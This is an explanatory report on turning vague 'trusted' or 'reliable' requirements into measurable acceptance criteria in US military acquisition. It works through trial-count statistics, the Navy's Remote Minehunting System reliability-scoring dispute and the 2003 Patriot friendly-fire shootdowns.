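# How vague trustworthiness requirements become acceptance criteria in military AI acquisition

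## How a requirement becomes a pass or fail decision

Military acquisition is how armed forces decide what equipment they need, pay companies to develop it, test it and put it into service. In the United States, the Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also used the name Department of War, oversees the process, and the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services run most of the programmes. Each programme starts from a requirement, a written statement of what a system must do or be. An official eventually has to decide whether the system has met it.

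Testers can check a truck's top speed almost directly against the requirement, but the requirement for the software that steers the truck often relies on a word such as "reliable", "trusted" or "dependable", which is too vague to test. Before the software can pass or fail, someone has to choose something to measure in place of that word, set a threshold (the lowest value the buyer will accept) and decide the test conditions. Different people make these choices, sometimes years apart, and some of them can revise what the others chose.

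### From a stated need to a test plan

Suppose the Army wants a driverless truck to carry supplies between two depots. Army officers write the requirement. Until 2025, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council commonly validated such documents through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The council is a panel of the services' vice chiefs under the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to JCIDS in a memo of 20 August 2025, returning requirements to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The published order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November.

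Under that order, the council stops validating the services' documents as far as the law permits and instead ranks the joint force's "Key Operational Problems" once a year. A service's document becomes a "joint performance requirement" only if the Vice Chairman signs a memo giving the legal basis for treating it as one. The Joint Staff then has 15 days for a single round of comments. A new board, chaired jointly by the Vice Chairman and the Deputy Secretary, can by exception single out one service's requirement for change or cancellation. The Army therefore writes the truck's requirement and can ordinarily rewrite it without asking anyone outside the Army.

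The order also told the services to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost. Hegseth concentrated that freedom in one post. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, quotes Hegseth's November 2025 announcement that authority would run directly from the programme manager to a "portfolio acquisition executive", the single accountable official for a group of programmes. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives these executives authority to "direct program outcomes, move money, and quickly adjust system features". The Air Force converted all its programme executives to the new post on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). An executive who is accountable for the delivery date and can adjust features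 has an obvious reason to relax a threshold that the system keeps missing. Sometimes this will be justified, because officers set thresholds years ahead and can set them too high. Outsiders can judge whether a change was justified only if someone recorded it and the reason for it.

The test and evaluation master plan brings measures and thresholds together. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), the manual for writing one, treats the plan as an agreement between the programme manager and the testers. The manager charters a working group to draft it alongside the acquisition strategy, early enough to shape the request for proposals and the contract. The plan's central tool, the "integrated decision support key", matches each coming decision with the measures and evaluation criteria the system must meet before the programme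 moves on, and with the data that would show whether it has met them. For the truck, the measure might be the share of trips it completes without a human taking control, the threshold 90%, and the decision whether to start full production. The Army then has an acceptance criterion, an observable result that determines whether it accepts the system or approves the next stage.

### Developmental and operational testing

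Developmental testing comes first. Contractor and government engineers use it to find faults and check the design against its specifications. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs the later stages, urges testers to introduce realistic conditions even at this stage, because redesign costs less early on.

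Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use "by typical military users". For the truck, soldiers from a transport company would load it, send it out at night, lose contact with it, and retrieve it when it got stuck. Each service has an operational test agency that plans and runs these tests. The contractor's employees may do only the jobs they would have in combat. For the test before full production, the trucks must be representative of the ones the factory will build and have the intended software.

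In some programmes, the phrase "operational test" covers much less than this. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, an "early operational assessment" can be an analysis of documents, models and early engineering data, and a later "operational assessment" can use prototypes. Programmes on one of the faster acquisition routes hold an "operational demonstration", which has to meet the standard of a full initial test only if the system will go straight into service afterwards. For a major weapon, however, the U.S. Code does not allow an assessment based only on simulation or paperwork to replace the field test required before the production decision.

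The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees all this and heads what this report calls the operational test office. The National Academies trace the arrangement to a 1971 law that required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress. The services then gave the testing to commands independent of the developers, and Congress created the office in 1983. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent. The Director is independent of every official responsible for acquisition, can take a view directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval, and may advise on developmental testing but not be responsible for it. The office needs enough staff to use that independence, and the Pentagon cut its staff in 2025.

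For a major programme, operational testing cannot begin until the Director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. The Director also decides how many trucks the department buys for the test. Afterwards the Director reports an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat". A system is effective if it accomplishes its mission, and suitable if forces can use it and keep it running. A truck that reaches the depot every time but needs two company technicians and a new computer each night is effective but unsuitable. The Director judges the results as a whole, so a system can miss one threshold and still receive a favourable opinion.

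### The decision to field

Congress does not allow a major weapon programme to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches that supply test articles and show that the factory can build the system, until initial operational testing is complete and both the Secretary and the congressional defence committees have the Director's report. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* still had this wording in November 2026. The production decision has to wait for the report but does not have to follow it, so a report that finds the truck ineffective also satisfies the condition. The law ensures that Congress receives the same report as the Secretary before the large order. If the department decides to put the system into operational use earlier than that, the Director has to report "as soon as practicable" after the decision, when soldiers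 may already be driving the truck.

Officials can also skip some tests with a waiver, which is formal permission to drop or relax a requirement or test. The clearest legal example is live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a combat-loaded vehicle to see what happens to the people inside. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary waive this test after certifying to Congress that it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", but the Secretary must explain how the department will evaluate survivability instead. The section on operational testing includes no similar power to waive the field test, though its main duties apply only to major programmes.

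People use "approved" loosely for several different events along this path, and a system can have some of these approvals without the others.

- **Meeting a specification** is an engineering result. The specification might call for a sensor that detects a 30-centimetre rock at 50 metres, and in the test the sensor detects it. A truck can meet every line of its specification and still fail to deliver supplies, if the engineers specified the wrong things.
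- **Acceptance under a contract** is the act by which a government representative takes ownership of the goods. The contract sets the criteria, so a company that delivers what the contract describes has normally earned its payment, whatever soldiers find out later.
- **Certification** is a specialist authority's finding about one property, such as safety, airworthiness or the ability to exchange data with other systems. The programme manager works out which certificates the system needs. The certificate for data exchange has to come before fielding.
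- **Approval for fielding** is a decision by an official with authority over the programme that forces should have the system now. That official weighs test results against cost, delay and the threat, and may reasonably accept a flawed truck if the alternative is a human driver on a mined road.

### Trust, trustworthiness and "reliable"

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on the system for a stated task in stated conditions. The Department of Defense's manual for test plans separates the two under suitability, listing hardware and software reliability in one entry and "user trust in the system" in another, alongside workload and ease of use.

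A tester can measure trust with a questionnaire, or by counting how often soldiers switch the automation off, but neither method measures trustworthiness. Soldiers who have followed the truck through two weeks without incident may trust it completely, although driving on dry roads provides almost no evidence of how it will perform in fog. Another unit may have seen one alarming swerve and refuse to use a truck that crashes less often than its human drivers do. Buyers have good reason to want both trust and trustworthiness, because even a trustworthy truck is useless if soldiers won't use it. But an Army that asks for a "trusted" truck and receives a high survey score has only learned about its soldiers' attitudes. It still needs trials, engineering analysis or an assurance case, which is a structured argument linking claims about a system to evidence, to find out whether the truck is trustworthy.

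"Reliable" describes the machine, but "the truck shall be reliable" cannot be tested because it leaves out five things. The first is the task, such as a 40-kilometre trip with five tonnes on board. The second is the operating envelope, the set of conditions the requirement covers, such as the roads, the weather and whether an enemy is jamming the radio. If the requirement does not state one, the contractor can test on a dry airfield. The third is a definition of failure, because a trip on which a remote operator took over for ten seconds could count as either a success or a failure. The fourth is the threshold, the minimum acceptable success rate. The fifth is the confidence, meaning how sure the buyer wants to be that a good result was not luck. Without it, a truck could pass by completing a single trip, since its success rate would be 100%.

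With the blanks filled, the requirement might read, "The truck shall complete at least 90% of 40-kilometre loaded trips on unpaved roads, by day and night, with no human taking control, demonstrated at 80% confidence." Testers can then work out how many test trips they need.

### How many trials

The simplest test allows no failures. The truck makes n trips, and it passes only if it completes all of them. Suppose that its true success rate is R, exactly at the threshold. If the trips are independent, the chance of completing n in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A worse truck has a smaller chance. The buyer wants the chance of such a lucky run to be no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence, so n has to be large enough that Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

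n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

For 90% success at 80% confidence, the formula gives 15.3, so the truck needs 16 trips without a failure. At 95% confidence, it needs 299 for 99% success and 2,995 for 99.9%. The number of trips at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the failure rate the buyer will tolerate, so each extra nine in the required success rate multiplies that number by about ten. At ten trips a day, 2,995 trips take 300 days. By law, a major programme pays for its operational test out of its own funds.

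Confidence of 80% means that a truck whose true rate is below 90% would pass the test at most one time in five. It does not mean there is an 80% chance that the truck is good. The risk of passing a bad system is called the buyer's risk. The opposite error, failing a good system, falls first on the producer, and the zero-failure test carries a high risk of it. A truck that really completes 95% of its trips has only a 44% chance of completing 16 in a row.

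Testers can lower that risk without raising the buyer's, but only by running more trials. All three designs below demonstrate 90% success at 80% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Trips needed | Chance that a truck with a true rate of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 44% |
| 1 | 29 | 57% |
| 2 | 42 | 65% |

All these figures assume that the trips are independent and that testers drew them from the conditions of use. Sixteen runs down one road on one dry afternoon are closer to a single trial repeated, because software that receives the same inputs will often do the same thing again, right or wrong. Spreading the trips across conditions helps, but it leaves few trips for each. If the Army cares about day and night, wet and dry, and jammed and clear, there are eight combinations, and 16 trips allow only two for each. Two trips without a failure demonstrate a success rate of only 45% at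 80% confidence. The 90% claim then holds only for the average over that mixture of conditions, and a truck that performs very badly on wet, jammed nights may well pass.

Repeating the test also undermines the arithmetic. A truck with a true rate of 85% has about a 7% chance of passing the 16-trip test once, but a 32% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Programmes have a legitimate reason to test again when engineers have fixed what went wrong, though strictly the earlier trips then describe the truck as it was before the fix. The Department of Defense's instruction handles this with a formal scoring process, in which testers decide which earlier data they may count and review data that later hardware or software changes could have affected. The instruction also encourages Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with new trials and can greatly reduce the number of trips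 needed, but this reduction depends on a judgement that the earlier evidence is still relevant to the new system.

Scoring alone can decide the outcome. Suppose the truck stops once in 16 trips under a zero-failure rule. If the scorers attribute the stop to a flat tyre instead of the software, they may discard that trip and run another. If the replacement trip is clean, the same truck passes instead of failing.

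## The Remote Minehunting System: what counts as a failure

The US Navy and the operational test office disagreed for years about how often an unmanned minehunting vehicle broke down. Their estimates from one set of trials in 2013 differed by a factor of six. The vehicle had a numerical reliability requirement, but the Navy and the test office disagreed about which breakdowns and which hours to count.

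The Remote Minehunting System consisted of a diesel-powered vehicle, made by Lockheed Martin, that towed a Raytheon sonar. The vehicle ran under water with only a mast above the surface. The Navy began the programme in 1993 and later planned to launch the vehicle from the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship that would stay outside the minefield. The vehicle could search on its own beyond the horizon, but the crew could identify mines on the seabed only while the vehicle was within line-of-sight radio range. After recovering it, sailors removed a hard drive and searched the sonar data for anything resembling a mine. The Navy later counted this "post-mission analysis" as operating time.

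### From 150 hours to 75

The Navy measured reliability as the mean time between operational mission failures, or operating hours divided by the number of breakdowns serious enough to spoil a mission. *Remote Minehunting System* (Bailey, Gallo and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Pentagon of the programme's rising cost, gives the original threshold as 150 hours. Seven tests between 2005 and 2008 gave results from 12 to 92 hours. In the test that gave 92, the system was available only 46% of the time, against a requirement of 80%. According to DOT&E, the operational test office, an assessment in August 2006 gave 76 hours, about half the threshold, and the Navy approved four more units the following month.

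The Navy suspended the initial operational test in June 2007 and cancelled a second attempt in 2008. In December 2009 it told Congress that the average unit cost had risen by 85%. This triggered the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to either end such a programme or certify that it should continue. About half of the increase came from the Navy's decision to buy 52 production vehicles instead of 106, but Bailey and colleagues traced 22 of the 85 percentage points to poor reliability. PARCA (2010), the Pentagon office that investigates cost breaches, blamed managers for failing to deal with problems "apparent since 2005" and for buying eight units that missed the requirement. It added that the vehicle had yet to reach "even the reduced requirements the Navy has now stipulated".

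The reduced figure was 75 hours. On 1 June 2010 the Pentagon's acquisition chief certified a restructured programme, withdrew the 2005 approval for production and ordered a "reliability growth program" of repeated testing and repair to bring the vehicle up to the new figure. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* for 2010 justified the figure with models in which the whole system reached its required 80% availability at 75 hours.

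The Navy had a reasonable case for halving the reliability threshold, even though the system kept missing it. The destroyer that first carried the system had room for one vehicle, and each Littoral Combat Ship would carry two. In its report for 2008, *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)*, the operational test office (DOT&E) had itself advised the Navy to reconsider the reliability requirement for the new ship. The later dispute was over whether the vehicle met the lower threshold.

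### What a 75-hour mean promises

The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, so a vehicle that has run for 49 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. If the mean time between failures is m hours, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−t/m). A vehicle with a 75-hour mean has about a 73% chance of finishing a 24-hour mission without a failure, compared with about 30% for a vehicle with a 20-hour mean. Even with a 75-hour mean, the chance of running for 75 hours without a failure is only 37%.

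To demonstrate the requirement, testers run the vehicle for T hours and count failures. If the vehicle's true mean is exactly 75 hours, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean T/75. For 80% confidence with no failures allowed, as in the truck's test, T must satisfy e^(−T/75) ≤ 0.2, which gives about 121 hours. If testers allow one failure, they must add the probability of exactly one. With x = T/75, the condition becomes e^(−x)(1 + x) ≤ 0.2, which gives x of about 2.99 and T of about 225 hours. The same method gives the other rows.

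| Failures scored | Hours needed to show a 75-hour mean at 80% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 121 |
| 1 | 225 |
| 2 | 321 |
| 3 | 414 |
| 4 | 504 |

Each additional event scored as a failure adds roughly 90 to 100 hours of testing. The model assumes a constant failure rate, but the true rate probably varied because some of the vehicle's parts wore out early and engineers kept changing the design.

### Two scores for the same trials

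The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2014) gave Congress the Navy's results for version 4.2 of the vehicle. In the growth programme's trials, which ended in June 2013, the system ran for 855 hours with a mean of 213.7 hours between failures, which works out at four failures. The programme office declared the third phase of improvements unnecessary and spent the savings on fitting the system to the ship. Sailors ran the system for another 385 hours over 18 missions that autumn, and the Navy counted two failures, for a mean of 192.5 hours.

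From the same autumn trials, the operational test office calculated 31.3 hours. DOT&E set the two sides' estimates next to each other in its report for 2015:

| Vehicle version | Navy estimate (hours) | Operational test office estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, before the growth programme | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| 4.2, autumn 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| 6.0, 2014–15 | 39 (partial data) | 22.7 |

In its 2013 report, DOT&E objected to the definition of reliability used in the growth trials. The Navy counted post-mission analysis as operating time, even though the vehicle was out of the water and switched off. The definition did not require a realistic load. It allowed extra maintenance if technicians finished within two hours, and it left out several critical failures that operational testers would have counted. The contractor also ran the trials from shore in mild conditions, so the vehicle never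 underwent the stress of being launched and recovered by the ship. DOT&E concluded that the result was "artificially inflated by at least a factor of two".

The result depends heavily on which hours are counted. The contractor's trials in early 2013 included 438 hours in the water. If these were the same trials as the Navy's 855 hours, four failures in 438 hours give a mean of about 110 hours between failures, which is still above the required 75. But showing a mean of 75 at 80% confidence with four failures takes 504 hours. Two more scored failures would have lowered the mean to 73.

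The autumn result was even more sensitive to the failure count. Two failures in 385 hours demonstrate the requirement at 80% confidence, but three do not. The office would have had to count about 12 failures in those 385 hours, instead of two, to lower the result from 192.5 to 31.3 hours per failure. It also disputed the hours, so its actual count was presumably lower.

The Navy could defend its number. The growth programme had its own written definition of the measure, and the Navy judged that the vehicle had met the reliability condition set at recertification. The definition makes some sense for a programme meant to find and remove design faults, since engineers might reasonably not blame the design for a fault that a technician cleared in an hour. Reviewing sonar data is also part of a minehunting mission, and the Navy described its 855 hours as "total system operating time".

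But a vehicle sitting ashore while sailors study its data has almost no opportunity to fail at sea, so including those hours raises the mean without testing the vehicle. The operational test office's scoring was not especially strict, either. To calculate its figure of 31.3 hours, the office counted only failures that the ship's crew could not repair without a maintenance unit or depot.

The office could not rewrite the growth programme's definition, but it could object to purchases and reject test plans. In December 2013 it objected to the Navy's proposal to buy more vehicles, partly because the chosen reliability measure would not ensure that new units were suitable. In 2014, according to DOT&E, it rejected a plan for an operational assessment of version 4.2 because the Navy did not intend to field that version. The Pentagon's acquisition chief postponed the production decision.

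### The vehicle goes to sea

Version 6.0 had the changes it needed to work with the ship. Here are the operational test office's scores for the vehicle alone:

| Test period | Operating hours | Vehicle failures | Mean (hours) | 80% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2014 | 139.0 | 3 | 46.3 | 20.8–126.1 |
| January–March 2015 | 163.4 | 7 | 23.3 | 13.9–42.0 |
| April–August 2015 | 265.7 | 15 | 17.7 | 12.5–25.8 |
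| All | 568.1 | 25 | 22.7 | 17.4–30.1 |

After the first period, the evidence was still compatible with a vehicle that met the requirement, because the interval extended well beyond 75 hours. By August 2015, the evidence was no longer compatible with such a vehicle. The mean for the whole system, including the sonar, was 18.3 hours.

Scoring took judgement even within one office. The testers counted at least seven failures of the whole system in a preliminary look at the autumn 2014 data, but their later table has six. Going from seven failures to six raises the estimate from 20 hours to 23, which didn't change the verdict, though one extra failure in the Navy's 2013 score would have.

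Michael Gilmore, then the Director, wrote to the acquisition chief on 3 August 2015 that reliability had "plateaued nearly a decade ago". Defense News' *Official* (2015) reported from a copy of the memo that he listed 41 failures and urged the Pentagon not to give the Navy's estimates to Congress. John McCain and Jack Reed, who led the Senate Armed Services Committee, then asked the Navy to consider other equipment. Two very different Navy reliability figures were published that month. Breaking Defense's *McCain, Reed Push To Replace LCS Mine Drone* (2015) gave 200 hours, which probably came from version 4.2. In USNI News' *McCain, Reed Chide Navy Over Problems With LCS Mine Countermeasure Package* (2015), Navy officials gave a preliminary figure of 39 hours for the latest runs. That was lower than the Navy's own estimate for version 4.0, which preceded five years of improvements.

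By then the Navy accepted that the vehicles failed too often, but it maintained that the system could still accomplish its mission. The operational test office responded with results from the 2015 trials. The ship launched vehicles 24 times and recovered them 18 times. The other six times, support craft had to tow the vehicle to port. With four vehicles, the ship averaged five hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of the planned pace. Shore-based staff did more than 4,000 hours of maintenance to support about 108 hours of minehunting. I think these figures refute the Navy's argument, because they do not depend on how anyone defines a mission failure.

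Lockheed Martin gave a different explanation in USNI News' *Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs, Will Pursue System of Systems Approach* (2016), citing joint assessments with the Navy that largely attributed the problems to integration with the ship, vehicle configuration and poor maintenance. The company also pointed out that the system had searched faster than required. Its explanation may well affect how much of the blame belonged to the manufacturer, but a captain who has to cross a minefield still has a vehicle that does not work. The operational test office scored 15 of the 17 system failures in the last test period against the vehicle.

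The Navy stopped buying vehicles in February 2016 and cancelled the programme soon afterwards. Defense Daily's *Lockheed's Remote Minehunting System Cancelled* quoted a senior official who blamed the vehicle's reliability, not the sonar. According to DOT&E, the Navy concluded that relying on shore-based measurements had given it "a false sense" of the vehicle's maturity and led it to send the vehicle to sea too early. The system never completed an initial operational test. In his Senate testimony that December, *The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Program*, Gilmore (2016) argued that the Navy could have saved millions by accepting objective analysis and committing earlier to an unmanned surface boat as the replacement.

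### Scoring an AI's mistakes

Scoring the sonar was more like scoring an AI system, because the sonar had to tell mines from other objects. The search-rate requirement set no limit on false alarms and excluded the time operators spent assessing the sonar's detections, so a system could meet it by searching quickly and marking every rock as a possible mine. In the 2015 trials, the sonar and its operators sometimes marked one mine as several contacts, and the ship launched further attacks on mines it had already destroyed. In an earlier test, sailors failed to report some mines that the sonar had correctly detected.

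Suppose the Navy trained an AI model to review the sonar images. Testers would have to decide whether three marks on one mine count as one success or as a success with two false alarms. If a sailor deletes a correct mark, the ship still sails towards a mine even though the model detected it. If a sailor catches a false alarm in ten seconds, the developer will want to leave it out of the count, much as the growth programme excluded failures repaired within two hours. The choice of denominator can also hide missed mines. If ten of 10,000 images contain mines, a model that never marks anything is 99.9% accurate. Once the developer retrains the model, the old score applies only to the previous version.

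Testers need to settle these points before the trial, when nobody yet knows which answer favours the system. The growth programme had a written definition and the operational test office rejected it, so a written rule is not enough. The developer and the independent tester should each score the same sample of recorded errors from earlier tests and compare their answers. The Navy had several years of failure records by 2010, and this exercise would probably have exposed the disagreement before the 2013 trials began.

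## Patriot in 2003: automated classification outside its test conditions

Between 22 March and 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Unlike the minehunting vehicle's breakdowns, these failures caused no dispute over scoring. The problem was the Army's prewar testing, which had focused on whether Patriot could stop enemy aircraft and missiles, in conditions much simpler than those over Iraq. The Army had assumed, without testing it, that crews would catch the software's mistakes.

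### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a van in which two soldiers watch everything the radar is tracking. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The Army first fielded Patriot in the mid-1980s to shoot down aircraft, and upgrades in 1988 and 1990 gave it a limited defence against short-range ballistic missiles. A later upgrade added software to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

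When the radar picks up an object, the computer compares its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria and classifies it. Some of the evidence comes from "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted version called Mode 4 and a simpler unencrypted code called Mode 1. Like a missile, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not answer the query.

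*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two firing modes. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of its crews after the shootdowns. The system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, although the crew can still abort the interceptor in flight. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence an engagement. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to direct each step, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

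Sources disagree about how long the crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, since neither source gives a starting point.

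### Three incidents in twelve days

The Tornado, ZG710, was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend when the interceptor hit it at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and the IFF query got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

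The British board found the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile very broad, because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

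US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but its longer list of causes is more useful to a tester, because transponders will sometimes fail and the buyer needs to know what the software and crew will do when that happens.

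On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other crew thought they were facing, and damaged the radar without injuring any Americans, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that the F-16's side mistook the battery for an enemy one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the lock as preparation to fire, but the published findings do not establish how close the battery came to launching.

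Lieutenant Nathan White died on 2 April, when a Patriot missile hit his F/A-18. Central Command's inquiry found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The summary was published more than 20 months after the shootdown (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*) and did not explain the misidentification.

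Hawley later gave a fuller account. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted to check each target again before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched to its own seeker, which detected the F/A-18 at the false missile's expected position.

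If Hawley is right, the software never classified the jet as a missile, and tighter classification criteria might not have saved White. The inquiry's public summary neither confirms nor rules this out. Hawley also thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about launch procedures. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight.

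### What the Army had tested

The Army planned an operational test of the anti-radiation missile software for May and June 1996. Under the test plan (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996), soldiers would operate the system against a flight simulator, track live aircraft without firing, and launch two missiles at two targets. The main measures were the share of targets the system "correctly evaluated" and the share it intercepted, both compared with the older version. Testers would also measure how well a battery survived simulated anti-radiation missile attacks. The Army completed the test successfully, according to *Patriot PAC-3 Missile System*, the report for 1998 from the operational test office (DOT&E).

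The requirement limited "leakage", the share of ballistic missiles that get through, to a classified percentage. It is unclear whether the Army also limited how often the system could mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. Without such a limit, broad criteria for identifying missiles look good in a test, because software that classifies every doubtful track as a missile will let few real missiles through. Requiring a high average accuracy over all targets would not have solved this problem, because a system that correctly classified 99% of friendly flights would still have misclassified about 410 of the 41,000 that the coalition flew during the war.

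The operational test office reported on the newer PAC-3 version in October 2002, five months before the invasion. Its 2004 report, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, said that the initial operational test had shown PAC-3 to be effective and suitable "against a limited set of threats" but had revealed significant problems. The Army had only one flight simulator for that test, so testers could examine only one battery at a time, whereas the coalition deployed about 60 in Iraq. The office recommended testing during exercises with many types of aircraft, and a year later, in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, it asked for more simulators to load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

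Even these limited tests had exposed parts of the problem. Hawley reviewed about 20 years of assessments and found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and crews' training did not cover it. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of the operational test office, said that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

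### Nine hits and two wrong engagements

Patriot's defenders could cite its record against missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credited it with destroying all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and called the missile defence a "substantial success". None of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board acknowledged that these missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, as the Scuds of 1991 had, but said they were still fairly demanding targets because they had to be intercepted at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

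Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information disputed the Army's "perfect" record in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), pointing out that the Army's own report documented 23 Iraqi launches. However, Central Command told Arms Control Today that crews had held fire on six missiles because of where they were expected to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). Ignoring a missile that will land harmlessly is a correct decision, so the share of launches intercepted is a poor measure of how well Patriot intercepts missiles.

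Nine hits in nine attempts demonstrate a success rate of only about 72% at 95% confidence. They provide no information about wrong engagements, because the chance of hitting a missile and the chance of shooting at a friend come from different sets of trials. The rate of wrong engagements also depends on what testers divide by:

| The two shootdowns as a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18% |
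| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible Patriot observations of friendly aircraft | Millions | About 1 in a million, or lower |

The general who commissioned Hawley's study considered the first rate unacceptable, but the last would look excellent in a test report. The number of flights is a reasonable middle choice of denominator, although many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several.

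If the Army had set a threshold of fewer than one wrong shootdown per 10,000 friendly flights, demonstrating it at 95% confidence would have taken 29,956 representative flights without an error, by the zero-failure formula used for the truck. There were more flights than that in the war, but there were also two errors, which raise the number needed to about 63,000, so the wartime flights did not demonstrate the threshold. The threshold would also have been too loose, because a system that only just met it would shoot down about four friendly aircraft in a war of this size. To reduce the expected number to one aircraft in ten such wars, the rate would have to be 1 in 410,000, which would take about 1.2 million error-free flights to demonstrate.

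No test range can fly 29,956 aircraft. A simulator could run that many tracks, but if every aircraft had a working transponder, testers would learn little about how the system would classify a Tornado without one descending towards an isolated battery. They would learn more from simulating that combination. If the software applied the same criteria every time, a few runs of ZG710's flight path with no IFF reply would probably have exposed the fault.

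### The crew as an untested safeguard

Patriot had a further safeguard against rare software errors because a soldier could abort the interceptor or refuse to fire. Hawley found that the Army had assumed operators would compensate for known classification errors but had never verified this in testing. Testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from system performance, and often relied on questionnaires to assess it. Officials commonly dismissed poor human performance in a test as a training problem to fix later, but usually didn't fix it.

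The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado queried the aircraft's IFF before firing and got no answer. This check added almost nothing, because the software had already used the lack of an answer as evidence that the track was a missile. Information from battalion headquarters or other radars would have been a more independent check, but the battery's poor communications limited its access to both.

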